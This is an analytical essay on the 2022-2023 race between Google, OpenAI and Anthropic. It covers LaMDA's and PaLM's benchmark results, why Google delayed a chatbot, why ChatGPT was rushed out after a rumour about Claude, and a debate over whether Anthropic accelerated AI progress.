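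Google's models scored close to GPT-3.5 on other tests in the same report. PaLM tied with it on a set of school science questions (85.2% each) and beat it on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to (85.1% against 81.6%). On the GSM8K math problems, Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics, scored 58.8% against GPT-3.5's 57.1%. PaLM was much worse at writing code and could solve few harder math problems. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives it 8.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 20.4% for Meta's Galactica.

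### What a paper score leaves out

None of these scores shows that Google had a chatbot as good as ChatGPT. On MMLU, a model only has to pick a letter, whereas a chatbot user wants a full answer and may have follow-up requests. The abstract of Google's PaLM 2 technical report, reproduced in *PaperGuide* (2026), also distinguishes the trained models from the products built on them and says readers should not expect the products to match the reported results exactly.

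A paper also leaves out the cost of running a model for the public. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, so it needed nearly eight times as many operations per token as Chinchilla. A research team can accept that for a few thousand test questions, but a company expecting millions of users would probably want a smaller model.

Google did have chatbots. The best known was LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, which Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described ten months before ChatGPT's launch. LaMDA wrote several possible replies to each message, discarded any that it predicted people would find unsafe, and ranked the others with this formula:

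score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's own estimate of the probability that human raters would describe the reply that way. Thoppilan and colleagues collected the ratings from paid crowdworkers, who talked to LaMDA about any topic they liked. The formula rewards good conversation but has no term for completing a task, such as fixing a program or drafting a letter, which many people used ChatGPT to do.

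Raters found 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, but a trivial program that responds to every question with "I don't know" and to every statement with "Ok" scores 70%. Only 73.2% of LaMDA's replies containing claims about the outside world could be traced to a known source, even though it could consult a search system. In one conversation, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibitions. It dropped the claim after two searches. Thoppilan and colleagues concluded that LaMDA was still far from the crowdworkers' level on safety and factual support.

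LaMDA was also a smaller training job than its parameter count suggests. Google ran 1,024 of its TPU v3 chips for 57.7 days at 56.5% of their top speed, which is 123 trillion operations a second:

1,024 × (57.7 × 86,400) × (0.565 × 1.23 × 10^14) ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The model Google had turned into a chatbot was trained with about a seventh of the compute that Epoch AI roughly estimates for GPT-3.5, and about a seventh of what Google used for PaLM. It was therefore well below the best model Google had trained.

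DeepMind had a second chatbot, Sparrow, whose training was much closer to ChatGPT's. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They started with Chinchilla and a prompt demonstrating good behaviour. Some participants chose the best of several replies at each point in a conversation. Others received one of 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice, and tried to get the chatbot to break it. The team trained reward models on both kinds of judgement and then used reinforcement learning, which LaMDA's developers had not done. When Sparrow gave evidence from Google Search for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

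By September 2022, Google and DeepMind between them had a base model that matched GPT-3.5's test scores, a method for making such models cheaper to run, and a working chatbot trained with human feedback. But different teams had developed these, and neither Google nor DeepMind had published a system that combined a model as strong as Flan-PaLM with training like Sparrow's. It is unclear how well such a system would have worked.

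### Why LaMDA stayed inside

From August 2022, Google let some Americans register for AI Test Kitchen, an app that offered a few narrow demonstrations of LaMDA. But the company had not released an open-ended chatbot to the public, and after ChatGPT appeared, its employees wanted to know why.

At a Google staff meeting in early December, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for some time, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that the company had similar capabilities. Entrepreneur reported that Dean cited the "reputational risk" and said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". He also said Google was looking to get the technology into real products. Gizmodo summarised the executives' position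 as a fear that releasing such models too quickly would damage the brand.

Events in 2022 support this explanation, although executives have an obvious reason to prefer it, since it implies that Google was responsible rather than slow. Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica in November, two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, and closed it after three days of criticism over invented scientific claims. Google had faced its own controversy that summer, when one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient.

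LaMDA's results suggest that accuracy was also a real problem. It can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also made things up and OpenAI released it anyway. But the same errors would harm Google more, because people rely on its search engine for correct answers.

Outsiders tended to stress advertising. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022 that digital ads had brought in more than 80% of Google's 2021 revenue. A person who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on an ad. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told them that Google had "a business model issue". He was then running a start-up with similar technology, so he had an interest in describing Google as stuck.

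Advertising explains why Google would hesitate to put a chatbot inside its search engine, but it explains less well why Google did not release a separate one sooner. By March 2023 managers were reassuring staff that Bard was a companion and not a form of search, according to Fortune (2023). A popular separate chatbot could still draw questions away from search, so concern about advertising may have played some part, but no executive gave it as a reason at the December meeting.

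Google's organisation probably slowed it as well. Its Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives, was used to being cautious about new products, and two separate research groups were working on chatbots. Some staff left, including two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had gone to found Character.AI by January 2022. The LaMDA paper therefore marks their work as done "while at Google". Their new company opened its own chatbot to the public that September, before ChatGPT was released and with far less money than Google had. However, a false statement from one of Character.AI's invented characters does less harm than one from Google.

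The best-supported explanation seems to be that Google was reluctant to release a chatbot of LaMDA's quality because of concerns about its accuracy and the risk to Google's reputation. Those concerns would not have stopped Google from building a better one.

### From alarm to Gemini

Google abandoned its caution within the month. Grant and Metz reported that management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had upended the work of many groups. Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to prepare new AI products before a conference in May.

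According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told four of his staff on a Friday shortly before Christmas 2022 to redo a presentation they had spent weeks preparing for the review council. In nine days Pichai had decided to ready a set of AI products immediately, and Walker now had to persuade the council to give up its usual caution. The newspaper called the decision an edict, which was unusual at Google.

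Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Two days later, reporters noticed a mistake in Google's promotional material. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator aims jab at 'lethargic' Google*, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value. Some of that fall may have been a reaction to Microsoft, which had presented its new Bing on 7 February, but the mistake still did the sort of damage Dean had warned about in December.

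When Bard opened to its first outside users on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch, it ran on a reduced form of LaMDA, and even the full LaMDA was much weaker than PaLM. Bard's poor reception that spring is therefore poor evidence of what Google could build, though it is fair evidence about the product. In April a television interviewer asked Pichai whether Bard hallucinated (invented facts) a lot. He said it did, and that this was expected because nobody in the field had solved the problem. Murray (2023) noted that Google had added a button for checking Bard's answers with an ordinary search.

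On 20 April Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. The merger brought together most of the people who had worked on Google's rival language models, and their main joint project was Gemini. At the May conference Pichai said Gemini was already in training, and Google moved Bard to PaLM 2 the same day. The move to PaLM 2 narrowed the gap to GPT-3.5, although Arena users still preferred GPT-3.5 to the PaLM 2 model they could test.

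Bard ran on PaLM 2 until 6 December, when Google switched it to Gemini Pro. An independent test published that month found Gemini Pro slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo. So a year after ChatGPT's launch, the free version of Google's chatbot had about caught up with the free version of OpenAI's. Google released the stronger Gemini Ultra, which scored about the same as GPT-4 on MMLU, to the public in February 2024.

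Google still had trouble with releases after it caught up in capability. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, recalls the backlash over inaccurate and ahistorical images after Gemini's debut. Google admitted it had "missed the mark". Later, its AI summaries in search advised people to eat glue and rocks. By then, Google was releasing products it would have held back in 2022.

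### What executives said later

Three of the people best placed to know discussed this period in late 2025, when all three had companies to promote.

Pichai said that autumn that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but had not yet got it to a level at which people would have been "okay with Google putting out that product". His account of the chatbot's quality is consistent with LaMDA's published results, but his estimate of a few months is harder to assess. Google did launch Bard within four months of ChatGPT's release, but its staff were under orders to hurry, and Bard was still not very good. Without ChatGPT, Google might well have spent longer improving it. Pichai also had a reason to give a short estimate, since shareholders might blame him for missing the biggest new product in his industry.

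Google's lawyers had a different reason to emphasise OpenAI's success. In the US government's case against Google's search monopoly, strong AI rivals were useful evidence that the market was already changing. According to press reports from the 2025 hearings, Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly users in March of that year and Gemini had 350 million. The ranking is believable, but it also supported Google's argument in court.

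Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said more bluntly at Stanford in December 2025 that Google had underinvested after publishing the transformer paper and had been too afraid to release chatbots because they say foolish things. Brin had stepped back from running the company in 2019 and returned to work on its AI models after ChatGPT came out, so he was placing the mistakes mostly in years when others were in charge and making the recovery look better. But he was also admitting an expensive mistake as a founder and major shareholder, and he gave the same reason for the delay that Dean gave in 2022, before the outcome was known.

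Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in December 2025 that Google could have "smashed" OpenAI if it had decided to take the company seriously in 2023. Fast Company Middle East's *Altman* connects this with his view that Google was slow to put AI at the centre of its products because it did not want to disrupt its search business. In the same interview, he called Google "still a huge threat", according to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'*.

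Altman's claim depends on Google having failed to take OpenAI seriously, but Google's code red, its edict to the review council and its merger of two laboratories suggest otherwise. He may have meant that Google did not rebuild its search engine around AI in 2023, which is true, but doing so would not have shortened Gemini's training. Altman also benefits from the idea that OpenAI survived because of Google's mistake, particularly since OpenAI was seeking another $100 billion from investors when he made the claim. In February 2023 he had described Google rather differently, as a "lethargic search monopoly" that ought to be worried.

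Still, he was admitting a weakness, which company heads seldom do unless they have some reason to think it is real. His remark is decent evidence that OpenAI's leadership saw Google as a dangerous competitor, but weak evidence that Google could have won in 2023.

### What the Musk lawsuit adds

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, brought out emails written years earlier. In one from December 2018, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins*, Musk, who had helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it a 0% chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He thought it needed billions of dollars a year. Altman replied that OpenAI had a good plan but was "not executing nearly fast enough".

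Musk's forecast was not strictly wrong, because OpenAI then got far more money, starting with Microsoft's first billion dollars in 2019. But his email shows how large Google's lead looked to a well-informed person four years before ChatGPT. That is a reason to be careful about ruling out a developer because its latest product is poor. OpenAI caught up even though it had fewer chips and less money in 2018 than Google had in 2023.

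The trial testimony deserves less weight. Musk said that when OpenAI was founded, Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI and there was "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He was arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so it helped him to describe that purpose as noble. But Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that beating an elite player at a video game in August 2017 had shown that OpenAI could compete with DeepMind, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Winning at a video game is little evidence of an ability to build language models, however, and both men were describing a time well before 2023.

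In November 2023, Altman and senior Microsoft executives exchanged messages about who should join OpenAI's board. GeekWire reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had once run Google's cloud business. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had objected to her because of her ties to companies competing directly with Microsoft in AI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, evidently still considered Google a competitor in AI. But Microsoft would probably have objected to Greene even if Bard had been very poor, because it also competes with Google in cloud computing and search.

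### What Gemini's later success shows about 2023

Google returned to the top in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the Arena in March, and Gemini 3, released in November, performed so well that Altman declared a code red of his own. According to Goldman, Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising.

The success of Gemini 2.5 does not show that Google was already a serious competitor in 2023. It does rule out one explanation for Bard's weakness, that Google lacked something essential which money and time could not supply. But in the two years between Bard and Gemini 2.5, Google merged its laboratories, trained with far more compute and brought Noam Shazeer back from Character.AI. It could also study everything its rivals had released.

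Gemini 2.5's rise to the top of the Arena in March 2025 is weak evidence of how close Google was to the frontier in early 2023. xAI's Grok-3 had reached the top a month earlier. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and early that year it had hardly any staff and no model. If a company starting from nothing could reach first place by early 2025, Google could have done so even from far behind.

The lead has kept changing since. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes Google as the laboratory to beat after Gemini's rise, then Anthropic by spring 2026, with OpenAI closing the gap again with GPT-5.5. Better models also did not immediately win Google the larger audience. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, while OpenAI reported 800 million *weekly* users for ChatGPT. Google's slow start in 2023 evidently lost it users that a better model two years later did not simply win back.

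Google's progress in 2023 and early 2024 is better evidence that it could catch up. It was already training Gemini in May 2023, and by February 2024 it had a product at roughly GPT-4's level.

### A verdict for each half of 2023

| Meaning of "serious competitor" | January to June 2023 | July to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in research | Yes, but behind OpenAI once GPT-4 was out | Yes, and about level with GPT-4 on MMLU by December |
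| Strong in released products | No | Not at GPT-4 level; near ChatGPT level by December |
| Able to catch up | Very likely with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4 | Yes |

The critic was right about Google's products. Bard was easy to access from May onwards, but few people who had compared it with ChatGPT would have preferred its answers, and that hardly changed before December. The criticism is unfair only if it includes Google's research, which had matched GPT-3.5's test scores before ChatGPT launched.

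Google's ability to catch up with GPT-4 in the first half of the year is the least certain entry, and hindsight makes it look more certain than it was. In June 2023 an outsider could see that Google had the chips, the people, a merged laboratory and a large model in training, but also that it had released two disappointing versions of Bard. Large training runs can go wrong, and Google had never built a chatbot that people liked as much as OpenAI's. A reasonable estimate would have been about a 75% chance that Google would match GPT-4 within a year. Even half that chance would have been hard for OpenAI to ignore when planning its next releases.

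## How rivals affected each other's release dates

The best-documented case of one developer changing another's schedule dates from November 2022, when Anthropic had not yet released anything to the public. In the middle of that month, OpenAI's leaders told staff to have a chatbot ready for the public in about two weeks. Several people who knew about the decision said the leaders were responding to a rumour about Anthropic. This conflicts with the critic's assumption that OpenAI set its pace by products its rivals already had on the market.

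### The two-week order

In February 2023, Kevin Roose of The New York Times published the first account of why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did, based on three unnamed people with inside knowledge of the company. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Some executives then began to worry that rivals, which Roose did not name, would upstage them with their own chatbots. They also thought that a chatbot running on an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the order to release it, which puts the order at about 17 November 2022.

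The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI's executives decided to release a chatbot without waiting for GPT-4 after hearing rumours that Anthropic would soon release one. She and Charlie Warzel had told a shorter version of the story in The Atlantic in November 2023.

As soon as OpenAI heard about Anthropic's chatbot, Sam Altman told employees to speed up a competing product, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (11 June 2026). A longer text of the same story in The Indian Express adds that some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant" on the company's models, while John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was working separately on a chat interface. At one point officials had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

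OpenAI could meet a two-week deadline only because most of the work was already done. It had finished training GPT-3.5 early in 2022, and nobody could have trained a comparable model from scratch in two weeks. OpenAI mainly had to finish the interface and prepare for public use.

### How independent the accounts are

The three accounts agree on the deadline and on an earlier intention to wait for GPT-4, but they are probably not three independent confirmations. Hao's article and book are one line of reporting, because the article drew on research for the book (Willison, 2023). According to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), the article relied on interviews with ten current and former employees. Some of those ten may also have spoken to Roose or to Reuters, since OpenAI was a small company in 2022 and few people would have known why its leaders were in a hurry.

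Roose's sources are the best evidence that fear of competitors played a part, because they spoke within three months of the event, before there was a well-known version of the story to repeat. Published accounts seem to have first named Anthropic a year after the event. By then it had become one of OpenAI's best-known rivals, so hindsight may have made some memories more definite. By 2026, anyone who spoke to Reuters could have read Hao's version first.

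OpenAI's staff have given different reasons on the record for releasing ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes in early 2023 that "none of us were that enamored by" the chatbot. According to the Forbes passage quoted in Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues had shelved it in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. They reversed course in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and as Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator, and similar products set off a boom in AI. Brockman gave Fortune a similar account, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity*. He said that early testers had not known what to ask the chatbot, that attempts to build expert chatbots had failed, and that the public release was a last-ditch effort.

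Anthropic does not come up in these explanations or in the staff recollections in techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), which describe a debate over timing. Researchers Christina Kim and Liam Fedus remembered colleagues who wanted to wait and launch something better. Releasing the chatbot on GPT-4 would have made sense, because GPT-4 was already in development. The recent failure of Meta's Galactica also worried the team.

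The two explanations could both be true. OpenAI may have chosen a general chatbot because the specialised tools had failed, and given staff only two weeks to release it because of the rumour. Its executives also had a reason to leave the rumour out, since Altman introduced ChatGPT as an "early demo" and "very much a research release", and rushing to beat a competitor would have fitted badly with that description.

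There is some reason to think that OpenAI reacted to Anthropic in particular. DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow in September 2022, and Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public the same month, but neither seems to have set off a similar rush at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and many OpenAI employees had taken their departure as a rebuke to Altman, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI may well have found news of a chatbot from former colleagues harder to ignore.

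The rumour very probably affected the date. It is less certain that OpenAI would have waited without it, because executives also wanted feedback from users and no longer had a better product to release first.

### A limit of about three and a half months

If the alternative was to launch the chatbot with GPT-4, ChatGPT came out 104 days early, or nearly three and a half months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The plan that Reuters reported was for March, with no specific day, so a launch on the last day of the month would raise the figure to 121 days.

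The real effect could easily have been smaller. OpenAI might have released the chatbot before GPT-4 even without rushing. If it had done so in mid-January, for example, the rumour would have brought ChatGPT forward by only 46 days. Another competitor might also have alarmed OpenAI during the winter.

Competition could have brought ChatGPT's release forward by more than three and a half months. If Forbes was right that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot, there may have been no firm release date, only a March launch that officials had considered. GPT-4 might also have come out later if OpenAI had faced less competition. The forecasters OpenAI consulted before launching GPT-4 thought that waiting another six months would reduce the danger of a race, and a company with less competition might have waited and launched both products in September 2023. The limit of three and a half months therefore holds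 only if GPT-4 would have come out in March regardless.

GPT-4 came out roughly when OpenAI had originally planned. Roose's sources remembered a plan to release it in early 2023, and Reuters' sources remembered one for March. So the evidence for a changed release date applies to ChatGPT, not GPT-4, although the critic thought OpenAI would have taken longer over both.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

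The rumour concerned Claude, which Anthropic had held back for safety research since spring 2022. Anthropic explained this choice in a post on 8 March 2023, six days before Claude's wider release. It also said there that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities even without publishing how it had achieved them.

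Anthropic also saw a danger in too much restraint. It argued that research it considered vital would slow dramatically if the most safety-conscious researchers worked only with systems far behind the frontier.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, interpreted the delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal. They were writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through, which makes it more believable than a mere promise. CSET distinguishes four kinds:

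- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a price that falls in the future, such as continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start but with a chance of earning the money back, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

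*Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, classed Anthropic's delay of Claude as an installment cost because the company was giving up possible future revenue. The paper said the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage. Toner's praise for a competitor attracted attention because she was on OpenAI's board at the time. But the paper was about what companies can signal, and it did not report how OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT.

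Anthropic's delay turned out to be very expensive, since OpenAI got the fastest-growing consumer application in history and Anthropic spent about three years catching up, according to Reuters. But it is hard to know how expensive the delay looked in 2022. Even OpenAI's own staff did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up a modest amount of money. If so, the decision is weaker evidence of restraint, though not worthless.

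The bigger difficulty is that Anthropic's decision not to launch its chatbot could work as a signal only if rivals knew about it, and Anthropic did not tell the public until March 2023. In November 2022, OpenAI could have heard that Anthropic had a chatbot without hearing that Anthropic had chosen not to launch it. CSET warned more generally that how a company reveals a capability matters, and that observers may misread signals without the right context.

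### How a withheld model could hasten a release

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a competitor with a finished chatbot is holding it back or about to release it. Anthropic had also begun a closed test of Claude by late 2022, and an outside tester could have talked about it, although Reuters does not say how the news reached OpenAI. OpenAI may therefore have moved its release forward in response to a model that Anthropic had held back partly to avoid a race.

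OpenAI may have overestimated how close Anthropic was to a launch. Claude did not become available on request until 104 days after ChatGPT came out, on the same day as GPT-4. Either Anthropic was not about to launch Claude in November, or it changed its plans after ChatGPT came out. In both cases, OpenAI was responding to what it expected Anthropic to do.

Whether Anthropic's policy sped up the chatbot boom depends on what the policy is compared with. If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it could, the boom might have started in the summer of 2022. If Claude could have been ready by the end of June, which is only a guess, holding it back delayed the boom by about five months. But if Anthropic had never trained Claude, there would have been no rumour about it, and ChatGPT might have arrived up to three and a half months later than it did. The critic's claim depends on this second comparison.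 Building Claude could have hastened ChatGPT even if Anthropic was right to hold Claude back.

If Anthropic had announced in 2022 that it was holding back its chatbot, OpenAI might have felt less pressure to release its own, provided Sam Altman believed the announcement. But every other developer would also have learned that a capable chatbot was possible, and Anthropic wanted to be careful about demonstrating such capabilities.

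Anthropic's restraint ended in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus, which matched or beat GPT-4. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the complaint that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then dropped the policy without saying so. An Anthropic employee has disputed that account online, recalling talk of thinking carefully about releases. If rivals believed Anthropic had such a policy, they had less reason to fear that it would release a better model than theirs, but there is no sign that this reassured OpenAI in 2022.

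### Context windows, plugins and the code interpreter

After March 2023 both companies had products on the market, so there were more chances for them to respond to each other. These are the main candidates, with dates as commonly reported:

| Date in 2023 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI; Anthropic | GPT-4; Claude on request |
| 23 March | OpenAI | ChatGPT plugins, including web browsing and a code interpreter, for a small test group |
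| 11 May | Anthropic | 100,000-token context window for Claude |
| 6 July | OpenAI | Code interpreter announced for all paying ChatGPT users |
| 11 July | Anthropic | Claude 2 and the claude.ai website |
| 6 November | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, with a 128,000-token context window |
| 21 November | Anthropic | Claude 2.1, with a 200,000-token context window |

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Claude's had been 9,000 tokens, and the standard GPT-4's was about 8,000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Claude*, Anthropic demonstrated the larger window by giving Claude *The Great Gatsby* with one line altered, and Claude found the change in 22 seconds. This was useful to businesses with long contracts or reports, and OpenAI didn't offer a window as large for almost six months.

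There seems to be no published statement or insider's account showing that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4 Turbo's window in response to Claude, or that Anthropic lengthened Claude 2.1's in response to GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had already offered some customers a 32,000-token version of GPT-4 in March, so it was working on longer windows before Anthropic announced its 100,000-token window. Such work also takes planning, because a standard transformer compares each token with every other one in the window, and going from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the comparisons by more than 120. Anthropic would have had very little time to start and finish the job in the fifteen days between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, though it could still have moved the announcement of something nearly finished.

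Plugins let ChatGPT use outside services, such as a travel site's search. The code interpreter let it write Python programs and run them on uploaded files. Neither looks like a response to Claude, which had no equivalent. According to the techyes history, OpenAI was also already developing the code interpreter and web browsing alongside GPT-4 before ChatGPT launched. There is no evidence that competition affected when OpenAI released these features, though it could have.

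The release of both Claude and GPT-4 on 14 March is more suspicious. A Microsoft manager in Germany had said publicly on 9 March that GPT-4 would arrive the following week, so Anthropic could have chosen its date with that in mind. Again, nobody involved seems to have said that it did.

Close release dates are weak evidence that one company was responding to another, because many occur by chance. Suppose two companies each make ten notable announcements in a year, on random days. That gives 100 pairs of announcements, one from each company. Two random dates fall within a week of each other about 4% of the time, since 15 of the year's 365 days are within a week of any given date. About four of the pairs would then look like quick responses even if neither company paid attention to the other.

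By 2026, people in the industry expected such responses. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the Arena leaderboard, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". But he was describing a fierce rivalry between two companies preparing to go public, so his remark is weak evidence about 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller.

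### Release dates and research

OpenAI had finished the model months before the order to release ChatGPT, so accounts like those of November 2022 can show that a company changed a release date, but not that it learned how to build something sooner.

Research did change in one later case, according to three Reuters sources cited in The Indian Express. Around late 2024, they said, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Here the leader influenced the follower, the reverse of what the critic described. The case is weak evidence that the field as a whole moved faster, because it is unclear from the report what those researchers would otherwise have achieved.

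ChatGPT's early release may have temporarily slowed some of OpenAI's research. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) reported that OpenAI quietly shifted part of the chatbot's load to its training supercomputer, while long-term work on its next models, including GPT-4, "took a back seat". GPT-4's main training run was over by then, so the disruption probably affected its tuning and testing, along with experiments for later models.

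## Whether earlier products meant earlier technology

Without the rumour about Anthropic, ChatGPT might have come out up to three and a half months later. That delay would hardly have slowed the field if the underlying technology had kept improving at the same speed. Most of the critic's exchange with Holden Karnofsky was about whether releasing products earlier also made the technology advance earlier.

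Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his post on 6 June 2023. One of its four recommendations was to support a "successful, careful AI lab", a company that keeps up with its competitors but worries more than they do about losing control of its systems. Karnofsky thought such a company could pay for safety research, establish practices for others to copy, and help safety-minded staff gain experience and influence. He argued that it could have little effect on the pace of AI progress if it never released anything more advanced than its competitors already had. He considered this the trickiest of his recommendations, with the most potential for harm.

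He also disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and co-founder and held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a good reason to check his arguments carefully, and several of them concern facts that outsiders can verify.

### The estimate of three to five months

The critic objected that another company at the frontier makes the leader nervous, so the leader moves faster and takes less care. Karnofsky agreed that this happens but thought the effect was small. He replied that in a field with many players, OpenAI would feel plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did, and he asked the critic for numbers.

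The critic generally distrusted the argument that others would have done the same thing anyway. The critic thought people who make this argument are too confident about a world they can't observe and overlook indirect effects. For example, one more important company may encourage others to invest by showing that the leader can be challenged. The critic also denied that the field had many developers, and estimated that about zero others were at the level of OpenAI and Anthropic.

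The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had caused, or would cause, two significant features that would not otherwise have appeared, and that it had brought transformative AI 3 to 5 months closer. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates, which the critic called vague, covered the previous nine months, roughly since October 2022. Most of the 3 to 5 months came from the critic's belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early because of Anthropic.

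Karnofsky answered that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI closer by the same number of months. The critic agreed, but thought it probably brings transformative AI closer by more than that, because an early product brings forward investment, recruitment and demand for chips, and better AI then speeds up AI research. The critic added that ChatGPT had changed the whole industry, which few products do.

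In his longest reply, Karnofsky gave five reasons to expect a smaller effect:

- The comparison should hold GPT-4's release date fixed. He had read in The New York Times that OpenAI rushed out functions it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4, which suggested that only ChatGPT's date had moved.
- Research would have continued in the meantime. The developers already active before ChatGPT mattered most, and they had enough money to go at about full speed for the few months until GPT-4.
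- GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and could have earned just as much, if ChatGPT had come out later. It would have attracted investors anyway, as would image generators such as Midjourney.
- Policymakers would also have taken notice later. Anyone who expects regulation to slow AI down should count that as a cost of the delay.
- Investment, recruitment and impressive demonstrations were all going to happen at some point before transformative AI. Bringing them forward by three months should not bring the end result forward by more than three months.

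He also admitted that in mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration and had been considerably more negative about careful labs. By 2023 ChatGPT was already out, and he thought one more company could add much less to the acceleration. He said he remained ambivalent.

That admission helps the critic, because most of the critic's 3 to 5 months comes from OpenAI's decisions before and soon after ChatGPT's launch, when, by Karnofsky's account, acceleration was more dangerous. His later view is relevant to whether anyone should have supported Anthropic in mid-2023, but it doesn't refute the claim about what Anthropic had already caused.

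### How many rivals OpenAI was watching

The critic and Karnofsky disagreed about the number of players partly because they were counting different things. The critic counted products, and the user votes of May 2023 support a very short list. Karnofsky's argument depended on how many companies could worry OpenAI, including any that were still training a strong model. Google clearly qualified, and Meta probably did too. Still, "lots of players" exaggerated the number at GPT-4's level.

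Karnofsky also assumed that pressure adds up across the field, so that removing one company out of ten removes only a small part of it. A longer list of companies would therefore not be enough to prove his point. OpenAI may instead respond to whichever rival seems closest to a launch, as it apparently did in November 2022. If so, the effect of Anthropic's absence would depend on how soon another company would have taken its place, and the number of more distant competitors would be irrelevant.

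The rush of November 2022 is also a problem for the safeguard in Karnofsky's post. Anthropic easily met the condition of not releasing anything more advanced than its competitors had, yet its unreleased model seems to have hastened ChatGPT's release. Even if a company follows the rule and avoids revealing new techniques, its competitors may move faster because they worry about what it will do next.

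The critic was right to distrust confident claims about what others would have done. But the estimate of 3 to 5 months deserves the same distrust, because it also describes a world nobody can observe.

### Whether the others were already at full speed

The evidence favours Karnofsky on GPT-4, which OpenAI released roughly when it had planned to. Without GPT-4, the critic's estimate depends on ChatGPT, which came out at most 104 days early if OpenAI would otherwise have launched it with GPT-4. That is about the middle of the lower half of the critic's range, but it only limits how much earlier the product came out. For the critic's estimate to reach even 104 days, the technology would have to have advanced by the full 104 days too.

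Karnofsky's claim about full speed is plausible for OpenAI, which had more work than its chips could handle. It is less plausible for Google and Meta. Both had the money to go faster, but their leaders did not choose to until ChatGPT alarmed them.

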